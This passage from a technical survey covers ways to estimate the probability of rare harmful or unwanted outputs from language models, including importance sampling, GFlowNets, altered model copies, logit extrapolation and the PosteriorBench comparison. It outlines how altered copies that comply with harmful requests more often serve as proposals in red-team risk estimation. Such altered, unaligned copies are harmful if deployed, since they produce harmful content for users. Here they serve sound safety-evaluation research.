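When training is imperfect, the ratios R(y)/q(y) vary, and the learned flow averages them in the wrong way. For a complete response, the longest stretch contributes this term to the loss:

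[ln F(empty) − ln(R(y)/q(y))]²

With the sampler held fixed, the best value of ln F(empty) for this term is the average of ln(R(y)/q(y)). If all rewards are positive and the training responses come from the sampler itself, that average is

ln Z − KL(sampler ‖ posterior)

The flow is then too low, and a divergence of 1 gives an estimate of 37% of the true value. If the training responses come from the posterior instead, the flow is too high, and a forward KL divergence of 1 makes it 2.7 times the true value. The other stretches also influence F, so the error in practice may not follow either formula. But the error is a bias from training, so drawing more responses afterwards doesn't reduce it.

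The weighted average has no such bias, however badly the training went, as long as the sampler can produce every possible hit. Poor training increases the variance instead. The responses must be new, because the sampler has already adapted to the ones used in training.

Comparing the two estimates is a useful but incomplete check. In the earlier example of an event with two equally probable families of responses, suppose the sampler reproduces the first family perfectly but almost never generates the second. Nearly every hit then has a weight of about p(S)/2. The learned flow settles near the same value, and the loss on these responses is close to zero. The two estimates therefore agree, even though both are about half the true probability.

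### When the reward is zero

A 0/1 potential causes the same problem here as in soft Q-learning. The loss takes the logarithm of the reward, so a single sample with reward 0 makes the loss infinite. Hu and colleagues avoid this by requiring positive rewards, and their own rewards are language-model probabilities, which are never exactly zero.

The usual repair is to give misses a small potential ε instead of zero. This changes the target. The total reward becomes

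Z_ε = p(S) + ε · (1 − p(S))

and even a perfectly trained sampler produces hits only p(S)/Z_ε of the time. For an event of probability 10⁻⁵, the effect of the floor is as follows:

| Floor ε | Total reward | Hit rate of a perfect sampler | Weighted responses for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.01 × 10⁻³ | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 50% | 100 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ | 99% | 1 |

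The floor does not bias the weighted estimate, because the evaluator computes it with the true 0/1 potential. The learned flow is much more sensitive to the floor. One can subtract the misses' contribution from the flow, but with a floor of 10⁻³, a 1% error in the flow is already as large as p(S).

A low floor looks better in the table, but it should be harder to learn. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the logarithm of the potential jumps by 16 between a miss and a hit, and the misses don't show where the hits are. Choosing a floor well below p(S) also requires a rough idea of p(S).

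Flooring does not solve the cold start either. Suppose training begins with q equal to the base model and no sampled response has yet produced the event. Every reward in the data is ε · p(y). The unchanged base model, with flows F(s) = ε · p(s), satisfies the balance condition on this data, so the loss is zero and training stops. An evaluator who used the flow at the empty response as the estimate would get ε, the floor they had chosen.

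*Distributional policy gradient* (DPG), which Zhao and colleagues compared with learned twists, trains the sampler q to raise the average of ln q(y) over the posterior. It estimates this average by weighting the sampler's own responses. DPG doesn't take the logarithm of the reward, so a miss gets a weight of zero and drops out, but a batch without hits provides no training signal. *Generation with distributional control* (GDC) builds on DPG. The user states what should be true of the texts as a group, for example that half of all generated biographies describe women. Among the distributions that meet these conditions, GDC finds the one closest to the base model, then uses DPG to train a sampler for it. If the only condition is that the event always occurs, this distribution is the posterior. Xun and colleagues, whose benchmark compares samplers on 21 tasks, still regard accurate posterior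 sampling with little compute as an open problem.

### What GFlowNet training has shown so far

In their experiments, Hu and colleagues try to produce good text and correct answers. Their best evidence for amortization is that a trained sampler also works on new inputs. In one test, they trained a sampler on 900 short stories to write a missing fourth sentence, given the sentences before and after it. On 100 unseen stories, its sentences scored 0.184 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.094 for supervised fine-tuning.

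In another test, GPT-J learned to solve addition and subtraction problems step by step with a simple calculator. The training problems contained three or four numbers. On new problems of the same length, and on longer ones with five numbers, accuracy was as follows:

| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
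| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

A sampler for harmful responses would need the same ability to generalize from some prompts to others. But these tasks had graded rewards, and for arithmetic Hu and colleagues also started the store of training responses with 50 worked solutions. They did not estimate Z, and they describe exploration as an open problem.

### Altered copies as proposals

An altered copy of the base model that shows the behaviour more often can serve as the proposal without matching the posterior, provided that its harmful responses resemble those the base model would give. Angell and colleagues use such copies with the plain importance-sampling estimate, and a judge decides which responses are hits. Stronger alterations produce more hits but also responses that are less natural for the base model, so the method has two ways of keeping the proposal close to the base model.

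One is to mix the altered copy with the base model at every token:

q_mix(v | s) = (1 − a) · q_altered(v | s) + a · p(v | s)

The mixture gives each token at least a times its base-model probability, so no token can multiply the weight by more than 1/a. This keeps every weight finite, but the limit can be very large for a long response. With a = 0.5 and 50 tokens, it is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. If the sampler instead chose one of the two models at random for the whole response, and computed the weight from the mixture of whole-response probabilities, the limit would be 2.

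The other is to have the altered copy write only the first few tokens and the base model write the rest. Each later token then multiplies the weight by exactly 1. In the earlier example, where the proposal is off by a factor of 1.1 per token, switching after ten tokens reduces the error in the weight from a factor of 117 to 2.6. This should work best when the opening largely determines whether the model will comply.

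Angell and colleagues choose the strength of the alteration, the mixing share and the switching point together. They generate responses under randomly chosen settings, then look for the setting that gives the hits the highest weighted average log-probability. This approximately minimizes the forward KL divergence from the posterior. For the harmful requests, they used 10% of the prompts for this search and then applied a single setting to all the prompts. The search works only if the altered copies already produce some hits.

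### The evidence for 10 to 20 times fewer samples

The main test used the same 313 harmful requests and five models as the repeated-sampling experiment. Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 responses per request from the proposal and compared the resulting estimates with reference estimates from 10,000 direct samples. Most agreed with the reference, and they approached it with fewer responses than direct sampling needed.

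A second test measured *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) and *hallucination* (making things up) in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. A language model scored every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and a response counted if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

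Angell and colleagues conclude that their method matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. The second claim is hard to verify with their reference values, which come from 10,000 direct samples. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, that many samples contain one hit on average, and 37% of references contain none. They excluded requests whose reference was zero, so for an event of probability exactly 10⁻⁴, the remaining references are on average 58% too high. The comparison is much more reliable for probabilities near 10⁻², where a reference contains about a hundred hits.

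Some of the method's estimates are also far too low to check against the references. For one request, the estimate was 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. These are importance-weighted estimates rather than extrapolations, but a single very low value could mean that the proposal produced only unnatural harmful responses and missed the more likely ones. Direct sampling did support the higher estimates, since harmful responses appeared after fewer samples when Angell and colleagues sampled the base models on the paraphrases with the highest estimated risk.

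They also use the estimates to forecast the worst case among future requests. If Q(c) is the probability of a harmful response to request c, the chance that at least one of n independent requests has a Q above some threshold τ is

1 − (share of requests with Q(c) ≤ τ)ⁿ

For example, if one request in a thousand is above the threshold, a set of 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Angell and colleagues estimated the share from 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests and reliably predicted the worst case in the other 70%. This forecast extrapolates from tested requests to untested ones. They seem to have split the paraphrases individually, so different wordings of one request could fall in both groups, which would make the test easier than forecasting for entirely new requests.

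The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments cover only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. Angell and colleagues show how to extend the estimate to reasoning models. The judge can ignore the reasoning, but the importance weight must still include every reasoning token, so long reasoning could greatly increase the variance.

### A separate proposal for each event

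Yang and colleagues train a new altered copy of the base model for each event, and they test their method, *Iterative Unalignment*, on much rarer events. In each round, they sample from the current copy and update it to favour the event, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. A separate graded signal replaces the event during training, so the method can start before any sampled response shows the event. After the last round, they freeze the copy and compute an ordinary importance-sampling estimate from new responses.

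The variance formula contains χ², but the penalty is a reverse KL divergence because that is easier to measure from a batch of the proposal's own responses. The largest contributions to χ² come from hits that the proposal almost never generates, so the batch usually misses them and the estimate of χ² is too small.

The right strength for the penalty changes during training. If it is too weak, the copy collapses onto a few easy hits, and if it is too strong, the event stays rare. Yang and colleagues adjust it according to the effective sample size, first over the whole batch and then, once at least 10% of responses are hits, over the hits alone. They acknowledge that neither the penalty nor the effective sample size can reveal a family of hits that the copy never produces. The penalty can't restore a part of the event that the stand-in signal ignores, so a signal that is too narrow can ruin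 the estimate, while one that is too broad wastes some samples.

Most of their events are the appearance of a particular token anywhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. One can get accurate reference values for these by sampling ordinary text from the model and adding up the probability it gave the token at each position, up to and including the token's first appearance. The expected total is exactly the probability that the token appears. Every text contributes a positive amount, even when that probability is 10⁻⁹, and the same texts can be used for every token in the vocabulary. The standard errors for the rarest events were around 1%.

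The study covers 319 events on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Yang and colleagues count how many responses each method needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The table shows results for ten-token texts from GPT-2 Small. The first row gives an average over ten events, and the last column includes the computation used for training.

| Event | Probability | Direct responses | Responses from the proposal | Gain in responses | Gain in total computation |
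|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 250,000× | 1,750× |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35× |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 196× | 11× |
| "the", "was", "people" in order | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 113× | 0.42× |
| "the", "was", "people" in any order | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,927 | 384 | 15× | 0.09× |

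By these figures, training one proposal took about as much computation as generating 50,000 to 70,000 responses directly. For the ordered sequences, the method began to save computation at a probability somewhere between 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. The gains were smaller for more complicated events, even rare ones, because the proposal has to cover more combinations.

Yang and colleagues also tested a profanity classifier that scores a text by summing a weight for each token. With a strict cutoff and ten-token texts from GPT-2 Small, they needed 64 responses from the proposal, compared with 34,858 from the base model. The proposal greatly reduces sampling for anyone who already has it, but training it would probably take more compute than sampling the base model directly.

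The gains remained large for texts longer than a single token. At 50 tokens, the average saving in total computation was still 949-fold for probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. On Gemma-2, the average number of responses in this range rose from 349 to 1,445 for ten-token texts, far below the 135 million for direct sampling.

A factor of ten is a loose standard, however, and the advantage shrank as Yang and colleagues required more accuracy. The strictest target they plotted was accuracy within a factor of about three, so the results don't show how much computation a relative error of 10% would take. The events were also favourable because each had an informative training signal. No one has shown that an equally good signal exists for a harmful response that only a judge can recognise.

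### Extrapolating from an altered copy

*Logit path extrapolation* gives up importance weights altogether. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, start with Qwen 3 4B and an altered copy that complies with harmful requests more often. At each token, they combine the two models' logits:

combined logits = α · (base-model logits) + (1 − α) · (altered-copy logits)

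At α = 0 this is the altered copy, and at α = 1 it is the base model. In between, compliance becomes rarer as α rises. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line once the rate is below 50%. They measure the rate where it is still high enough to count, fit a line and extend it to α = 1:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move down in steps of 0.05, drawing ten responses at each value, until at least half comply.
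2. Move back up from there, drawing up to 100 responses at each value, and stop when none comply.
3. Fit a line to the logarithms of the measured rates and read off its value at α = 1.

Every rate used for the fit is measured directly, but the result is an extrapolation and can be very sensitive to chance. Suppose 10 of 100 responses comply at α = 0.5 and 1 of 100 at α = 0.7. A line through these points gives 3 × 10⁻⁴ at α = 1. With one more compliant response at α = 0.7, the estimate rises to 1.8 × 10⁻³, almost six times higher. Fitting more points reduces this sensitivity, but no amount of sampling corrects the estimate if the true relationship is curved.

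The claimed saving of up to 30 times is for sorting prompts. Pernice and Aranguri started with prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and kept those with which the base model never complied in 100 responses. They divided these into prompts with at least one compliant response in 100,000 and prompts with none. They measured how well each method separated the two groups by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. Logit path extrapolation matched the AUROC of direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses.

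An AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were a hundred times too low. The result supports using the method to find the prompts that deserve more testing, but it doesn't show how accurate the probabilities are.

Logit path extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test, but that baseline drew all its responses from the altered copy, without the mixing, switching or tuning that Angell and colleagues use to reduce variance. A tuned proposal might have done considerably better.

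A reader's comment below the post describes how the extrapolation can fail. Suppose the base model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million responses and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The altered copy often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". The measured rates then reflect only "numbskull", and the extrapolated line gives an estimate of one in a million, about eleven times too low. Importance sampling with this copy would usually give the same wrong answer but, unlike the extrapolation, would still be correct on average over many runs.

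The same commenter proposes limiting how much the altered copy can raise the probability of any token. If the sampler tracks these limits and switches to the base model once their product reaches a total of C, no response can become more than C times as likely as it was originally. The event's probability can't rise by more than that factor either, so

p(S) ≥ (hit rate of the limited sampler) / C

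With C = 1,000 and a hit rate of 5%, the base model's probability of producing the event is at least 5 × 10⁻⁵, apart from sampling error in the hit rate. The bound doesn't require a straight line or stable importance weights. But it could be far below the true value, and Pernice and Aranguri did not test it.

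## When an unbiased estimate can be trusted

Importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo give unbiased estimates even when the proposal or the scores are poor, as long as neither rules out a possible hit. Because even a badly tuned sampler is unbiased, we can infer little about the error of a single run from unbiasedness alone.

Unbiasedness limits how often an estimate is far too high. If an estimate is never negative and averages p(S), it can be c or more times p(S) in at most 1/c of all runs. A run that returns 10⁻⁵ therefore shows with 95% confidence that p(S) is at least 5 × 10⁻⁷. Unbiasedness does not limit how often an estimate is too low. For example, 99% of runs could return almost zero if the other 1% were high enough to bring the average up to p(S). This is a problem for safety testing, where the main worry is that the true probability is higher than the estimate. It is also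 a reason to prefer a loss that penalizes underestimates more heavily.

### Why most runs come out too low

In the earlier two-family example, half of the proposal's responses are hits, but only one hit in a thousand comes from the second of the two equally probable families. The table shows the effect of larger runs, with estimates given as multiples of the true probability.

| Samples per run | Runs that miss the second family | Median estimate | Added by each second-family hit | Runs within 25% of the truth |
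|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0.5 | 10 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 3,000 | 22% | 0.83 | 0.33 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 74% |

The mean estimate is exactly 1 in every row. With small runs, the median is half the mean because a few very high estimates raise the mean.

This affects how an evaluator should combine runs. Twenty runs of 100 samples might give nineteen estimates near 0.5 and one near 10.5. The high estimate is the only evidence of the second family. Discarding it as an apparent error, or reporting the median, gives about half the true value.

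### How many samples a proposal needs

Write p_S for the posterior and ρ(y) = p_S(y)/q(y) for the factor by which the proposal under-represents a response y. This is the importance weight divided by p(S). Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of samples needed is roughly exp(L), where L = KL(p_S ‖ q) is the forward KL divergence, the average of ln ρ over the posterior. Their theorem has two halves, for any t ≥ 0 and any δ between 0 and 1:

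with n = exp(L + t) samples: mean relative error ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2 · √P(ln ρ > L + t/2)

with n = exp(L − t) samples: P(estimate ≥ (1 − δ) · p(S)) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P(ln ρ ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − δ)

The probabilities on the right are for a response drawn from the posterior. Both are small only if ln ρ is close to its average for nearly all such responses, which is the theorem's main condition.

Too few samples give a low estimate because they tend to miss part of the event. Suppose some part of the event consists of responses with ρ above 10n. The proposal produces these responses less than 1/(10n) times as often as the posterior does, so n draws contain fewer than 0.1 of them on average. At least nine runs in ten therefore contain none of these responses.

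For direct sampling, ρ is 1/p(S) for every response in the event, so the condition holds perfectly and the threshold is the usual 1/p(S) samples. The theorem's error bounds are much looser than its threshold. They require about 10,000 expected hits for a 10% error, although 100 are enough. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the theorem's error term shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds.

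The two-family example violates the condition. In it, ρ is about 1 for half of the posterior and 1,000 for the other half, so ln ρ is about 0 or 6.9 and never near its average of 3.45. The formula exp(L) gives 32 samples, but the table shows that a reliable estimate takes thousands.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with an exact condition. The condition applies to a sequence of problems that may become harder and harder, each with its own sample size n. The estimate divided by the true value converges to 1 if and only if ρ(y)/n converges to zero for a response y drawn from the posterior. In practice, n must be far larger than ρ(y) for nearly all responses drawn from the posterior. For the two families, n must be far more than 1,000, which agrees with the table.

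Choosing n from the variance is more cautious. *Beyond exponential tilting* points out that exp(L) is at most the chi-squared divergence plus one, and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. In the two-family example, the relative variance of a single sample is about 500, so a relative error of 10% takes about 50,000 samples.

### Break-even with direct sampling

The divergence L combines two problems, missing the event and producing the wrong mix of hits. Let q_S be the distribution of the proposal's hits. For any response in S, q(y) = q(S) · q_S(y), where q(S) is the hit rate, so

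ln [p_S(y)/q(y)] = ln [p_S(y)/q_S(y)] + ln [1/q(S)]

Averaging over the posterior gives

KL(p_S ‖ q) = KL(p_S ‖ q_S) + ln(1/q(S))

For direct sampling, the first term is zero and the second is ln(1/p(S)). To this order of accuracy, a sampler therefore needs fewer responses than direct sampling only if

KL(p_S ‖ q_S) + ln(1/q(S)) < ln(1/p(S))

For p(S) = 10⁻⁵, the right-hand side is 11.5. A proposal with a 10% hit rate uses 2.3 of this, leaving at most 9.2 for the mismatch between its hits and the posterior. The mismatch usually grows with the length of the response, but the limit stays at 9.2, which is 0.092 per token over 100 tokens and 0.031 per token over 300.

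If the mismatch is 5, the total is 7.3, which corresponds to about 1,500 samples instead of 100,000. This saving is optimistic. If ln ρ is roughly normally distributed, its standard deviation is the square root of twice the mismatch, or about 3.2. Responses one standard deviation above the average then need about 24 times as many samples, or 35,000, and about a sixth of the posterior lies beyond that. The rule is therefore more reliable for ruling out hopeless proposals than for predicting savings, and it leaves out the compute needed for training.

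A proposal can satisfy the rule and still do worse than direct sampling. If the second family has ρ = 10⁷ instead of 1,000, the divergence rises to only 8.1, still well below 11.5. But a million samples from the proposal would miss the second family 95% of the time, while a million direct samples would contain about five hits from each family. Conversely, a proposal that can never produce 1% of the event has infinite divergence and so fails the rule, but its estimates are only 1% too low on average.

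Beh and colleagues prove a safer version that does not require ln ρ to stay near its average. If KL(p_S ‖ q) becomes negligible compared with ln(1/p(S)) as the problems get harder, importance sampling converges whenever direct sampling does. A KL divergence only slightly below the break-even point is not enough for this guarantee.

Beh and colleagues also question whether a good proposal keeps its advantage over direct sampling at high accuracy. In their test case, the event is that a normally distributed quantity exceeds a high threshold, and the proposal is the normal distribution closest to the posterior. As the event becomes rarer, the divergence between the proposal and the posterior approaches 0.42, so a small sample gives a rough estimate. But the weights have such a heavy tail that their variance is infinite. They conjecture that once there are enough samples for both methods to work,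 direct sampling may converge faster.

A language model's responses have limited length and a finite vocabulary, so the estimate's variance is finite as long as the proposal can produce every hit. Very large weights are still a concern. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice, with the advantage of their trained proposals shrinking as they demanded more accuracy.

### What resampling changes

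The break-even rule applies to weights of whole responses. Sequential Monte Carlo instead averages the weights across samples at each token and multiplies the averages, which can avoid exponential growth in the number of samples needed.

If the scores were the optimal twist, each token's weight would be its probability under the posterior divided by its probability under the proposal, apart from a constant factor at the first token. The variance formula of Bon and Lee would then have one term per token, equal to the relative variance of that weight. For example, if a response has 100 tokens with a divergence of 0.2 each, the total divergence is 20. Importance sampling would need roughly e²⁰ samples, or 500 million, far more than direct sampling needs for an event of probability 10⁻⁵. If the log weights are roughly bell-shaped, however, each token has a relative variance of only about 0.5.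 The terms then add up to 50, and about 5,000 particles would give a relative error of 10%.

With many particles, sequential Monte Carlo beats direct sampling when these terms add up to less than about 1/p(S), the relative variance of one direct sample. Real scores are worse than the optimal twist, and their errors make the terms larger.

Resampling does not prevent the skew. In the earlier example, a tenth of the harmful responses had an unexpected opening. Such openings scored very low, so nearly every run missed those responses, although the estimate was still unbiased.

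### Why the usual checks can all pass

In a typical run of 100 samples from the two-family example, other measures besides the effective sample size also look excellent. The hit rate is 50%, and the relative error calculated from the spread of the weights is about 10%, but the true error is 50%.

Repeating the run may not reveal the error. Ten independent runs have a 61% chance of all missing the second family, in which case their estimates all fall close to half the true value. Retraining the sampler from a different starting point is a stronger test, because the new sampler may find a different family. But samplers trained on the same signal can all miss the same part of the event.

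The estimated variance is unreliable in general. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, there is a fixed sample size by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below that tolerance, however hard the problem is. The sample size in their proof is too large to use in practice, about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, but they also give a practical example. They weight samples of 100 fair coin tosses to represent tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, so the average weight should be 1. In a run of up to a million samples, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout, even when the actual error was much larger.

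*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an alternative to the ordinary effective sample size, based on the KL divergence between the normalized weights and equal weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest another test, which divides the largest weight by the sum of all weights, averages this share over repeated runs, and accepts the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. This test correctly rejected small samples in the coin example.

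Neither check can detect a family of responses that never appears in the sample. With 50 equal weights and 50 zeros, the KL-based effective sample size is also 50. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample to their own test, in which one outcome has half of the target's probability but the proposal draws it on average only once in N samples. The test passes long before the sample size n reaches N. All these checks use only responses that the proposal produced, so detecting a missing family requires responses from another source.

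### Bounds from both sides

Zhao and colleagues bound ln Z from below with ordinary runs and from above with runs that each contain one exact posterior sample.

The lower bound is the average of ln Ẑ over ordinary runs of sequential Monte Carlo, which is at most ln Z by Jensen's inequality. For the upper bound, the algorithm changes as follows:

1. Take one exact posterior sample and assign it to one of the K particles.
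2. At each token, extend that particle with the sample's own next token and extend the other K − 1 from the proposal as usual.
3. When resampling, always keep at least one copy of the exact sample's text so far. Its weight may earn it further copies.
4. Calculate Ẑ from the average weights in the usual way.

The average of ln Ẑ over these seeded runs is at least ln Z. The reason is simplest with one particle. The seeded run then just gives the exact sample's weight, p(y)φ(y)/q(y), and the average logarithm of that weight over the posterior is

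ln Z + KL(posterior ‖ q)

With more than one particle, the same argument applies to whole runs instead of single responses. A seeded run has the same distribution as an ordinary run, except that each outcome is Ẑ/Z times as likely. Runs with very high estimates, which are rare in ordinary sampling, therefore appear in proportion to their contribution to the mean.

In the two-family example with 100 samples per run, nearly all ordinary estimates are about half the true value. About half of the seeded runs start from a second-family response, and their estimates are more than ten times too high. Converted back from logarithms, the two bounds are about 0.58 and 2.5 times the true probability. The evaluator can tell from this gap that the sampler is unreliable, even though the ordinary runs gave similar estimates.

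The lower gap is the reverse KL divergence between ordinary and seeded runs, and the upper gap is the forward one. The two gaps add up to at least the sum of the two KL divergences between the posterior and the distribution of a single response selected from the sampler's final particles. So if the bounds nearly meet, the estimate is accurate and the distribution of the sampler's responses is close to the posterior. In the toxic-story experiment, both bounds tightened as Zhao and colleagues added particles, which is their evidence that the learned twist gave accurate estimates.

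The guarantee applies to averages over many seeded runs, each with a fresh exact sample. If an evaluator has only one exact sample and it comes from the first family, every seeded run that reuses it will probably return about half the true value, and the bounds will be close together around the wrong value. Five exact samples have a 94% chance of including both families. The evaluator needs 29 for a 95% chance of including a family that makes up a tenth of the posterior.

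Exact samples also allow a test that takes less computation, based on the condition of Beh and colleagues. The test divides the weight of each exact sample, p(y)/q(y), by n times the estimate. If the result is not far below 1, the run was too small. For a second-family sample and a typical run of 100, the result is about 20.

### Where exact samples come from

Direct sampling is the dependable source of exact samples for a fixed rare event S, and it takes an average of 1/p(S) responses to get one. Zhao and colleagues had no exact samples for a more extreme version of the toxic-story target and showed only an example of the generated text.

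The upper bound therefore takes a lot of computation for a single event. At a probability of 10⁻⁵, getting the 29 exact samples would take about 2.9 million responses sampled directly from the model, and those responses would already give the probability to within about 19%. The bounds are more useful for validating a sampler on a few prompts before applying it to many, although good results on the tested prompts don't guarantee good results on the others.

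Other sources of hits lack the guarantee. Users report only some of the harmful responses a model produces, often for different prompts, and another trained sampler may miss the same kinds of hits as the first. Hits from these sources can still show that the proposal gives some text too little probability, if a plausible hit has an enormous weight. Finding no such hit doesn't prove that the proposal covers everything it should.

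### Mixing in the base model

A *defensive mixture* limits the damage from a bad proposal. For each response, the evaluator uses the base model with probability a and the proposal otherwise:

q_mix(y) = (1 − a) · q(y) + a · p(y)

The evaluator chooses between p and q once per response, rather than at every token as Angell and colleagues do, so the weight p(y)/q_mix(y) never exceeds 1/a. This whole-response mixture takes little extra computation because importance sampling already requires both p(y) and q(y) for each response drawn from the proposal. Chatterjee and Diaconis trace a related use of mixtures to the statistician Tim Hesterberg.

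The limit on the weights also limits the variance. The average squared weight of the hits is at most 1/a times their average weight, which is p(S), so

relative variance ≤ (1/n) · [1/(a · p(S)) − 1]

With a = 0.1, the mixture needs at most about ten times as many samples as direct sampling. If the proposal is good, the mixture needs about 11% more samples than the proposal alone.

However, a defensive mixture finds a missing family no faster than its direct samples from the base model do, so its estimate is still skewed, though unbiased. Suppose p(S) = 10⁻⁵ and the proposal never produces the second family. Of 10,000 responses from the mixture, about 1,000 come from the base model, and the chance that they include a second-family hit is 0.5%. If one appears, its weight of 10 makes the estimate about a hundred times too high.

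### Checking against direct samples

The most obvious test of a sampler is to compare its estimate with the number of hits in a large direct sample. Suppose the sampler gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ for an event whose true probability is 10⁻⁵. This estimate implies 10 hits in two million direct responses, but the true average is 20. A test that rejects a correct estimate less than 5% of the time would detect the error in 84% of cases. With one million responses, it would detect the error in only 54%.

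Examining the hits is more efficient than just counting them. Half a million direct responses would produce about five hits on average. Each hit is an exact posterior sample, and the evaluator can calculate its weight under the proposal. A hit from a family that the proposal rarely produces has a very large weight, so the evaluator can detect a problem from one such hit that would not be visible from a count of five.

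The evaluator can then include the direct responses in the estimate by pooling them with the proposal's responses and treating the pool as a sample from a defensive mixture, with a equal to the fraction of pooled responses that are direct. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal was not trained or tuned on the direct responses.

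## What a learned sampler costs compared with direct sampling

A trained sampler saves computation only if building it takes less compute than generating the direct responses it replaces. This condition is hard to meet for methods that learn from hits, because collecting h hits from the base model takes about h/p(S) responses, and those responses already give a direct estimate with a relative error of about 1/√h before training begins.

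Such a method can still need fewer responses in total than direct sampling if it learns enough from a few hits. At a probability of 10⁻⁵, ten hits take a million responses on average. If a sampler trained on those hits then needed only 1,000 responses for a relative error of 10%, the total would be about a tenth of the ten million that direct sampling needs. But ten hits may not represent the whole event. A kind of response that makes up a tenth of the posterior is missing from 35% of such training sets.

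GFlowNets, DPG and contrastive twist learning (CTL) draw their training responses from the sampler itself. As the sampler improves, it produces hits more often, so each new training example can take fewer responses. PosteriorBench, a benchmark by Xun and colleagues, gives the best evidence on whether this saves computation overall.

### How PosteriorBench measures cost

Xun and colleagues studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small chat model, and cut off its responses at 50 tokens. They took 20 short questions from real chat logs and sampled 50 million responses to each, a billion in all. They used text rules to label every response for seven features: an em dash, a Chinese character, a mention of ChatGPT, a particular swear word, the word "goblin", a word repeated three times in a row, and the pattern "it's not X, it's Y". For 108 of the 140 pairs of question and feature, at least 500 responses had the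 feature. For each feature, they chose the rarest, the median and the most common of these pairs, which gave 21 tasks with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

Each method receives the base model and a function that returns yes or no for any response. The comparison counts the *inferences* each method uses to build a sampler. Generating a response, computing its probability and computing a gradient on it each count as one inference. This count is within a factor of two of the actual computation, but it leaves out calls to other language models, such as one that writes prompts. The finished sampler must produce a hit at least 10% of the time and use at most two inferences per response.

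Xun and colleagues then compare the sampler's hits to the true posterior, using forward KL to measure coverage and reverse KL to measure realism. They estimate the forward KL from 250 held-out true hits per task (fewer on some of the additional tests). They cap each response's contribution at 50 so that one response the sampler can't produce doesn't make the score infinite. A sampler that fails the 10% rule gets the scores of a trivial sampler that always returns the same hit, including a forward KL of 50.

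### Fine-tuning on true hits is hard to beat

The baseline is to draw responses from the base model, keep the hits and fine-tune the model on them. Xun and colleagues compared it with GFlowNets, CTL, GDC and two versions of DPG. They also tested methods that need no training. One adds a steering vector to the model's activations, another uses a fixed instruction, and a third has a language model write up to 131,072 candidate system prompts and picks the best.

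The training-free methods improved little after about 10⁵ inferences, and their KL divergences stayed high. Fine-tuning kept improving and matched them after about 10⁶ inferences. No earlier training method clearly beat fine-tuning with the same compute. GFlowNet training had a lower reverse KL than fine-tuning when given the most compute, but the difference was less than one standard error.

The table shows the training methods at about 5 × 10⁵ inferences, with three runs on each of the 21 tasks.

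| Method | Failed runs, of 63 | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Median hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on true hits | 0 | 10.0 | 17.2 | 24% |
| GFlowNet | 10 | 13.5 | 20.5 | 91% |
| CTL | 6 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 44% |
| GDC | 2 | 22.7 | 26.8 | 29% |
| DPG | 19 | 36.4 | 68.1 | 21% |

The second version of DPG had a median hit rate of only 2.1%, so most of its runs failed.

Most failures were on tasks with probabilities below 10⁻⁴, where the methods found few hits to learn from. Each failure counts as a forward KL of 50 in the average. Without its ten failures, GFlowNet's average would be about 6.6, compared with 10.0 for fine-tuning. That comparison favors GFlowNet, because fine-tuning's average still includes the hardest tasks. But it suggests that GFlowNet training works fairly well once it has found some hits, and that finding them is the main obstacle.

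The 10% rule doesn't explain the ranking either. When Xun and colleagues lowered the threshold to 1%, few of the failed runs other than DPG's succeeded, while fine-tuning's KL divergence in both directions fell by more than half.

### How well the samplers estimate p(S)

A lower KL helps rare-event estimation only if it improves the probability estimate, so Xun and colleagues computed an importance-sampling estimate from 960 responses of each sampler and compared it with the value from the 50 million direct responses. The best prompt-based methods levelled off at an average error of 3 to 4.5 in the natural log of the probability, or a factor of 20 to 90. Fine-tuning at its largest budget was typically off by a factor of about four. Mixing the sampler with the base model, as Angell and colleagues do, reduced that factor to about 3.3.

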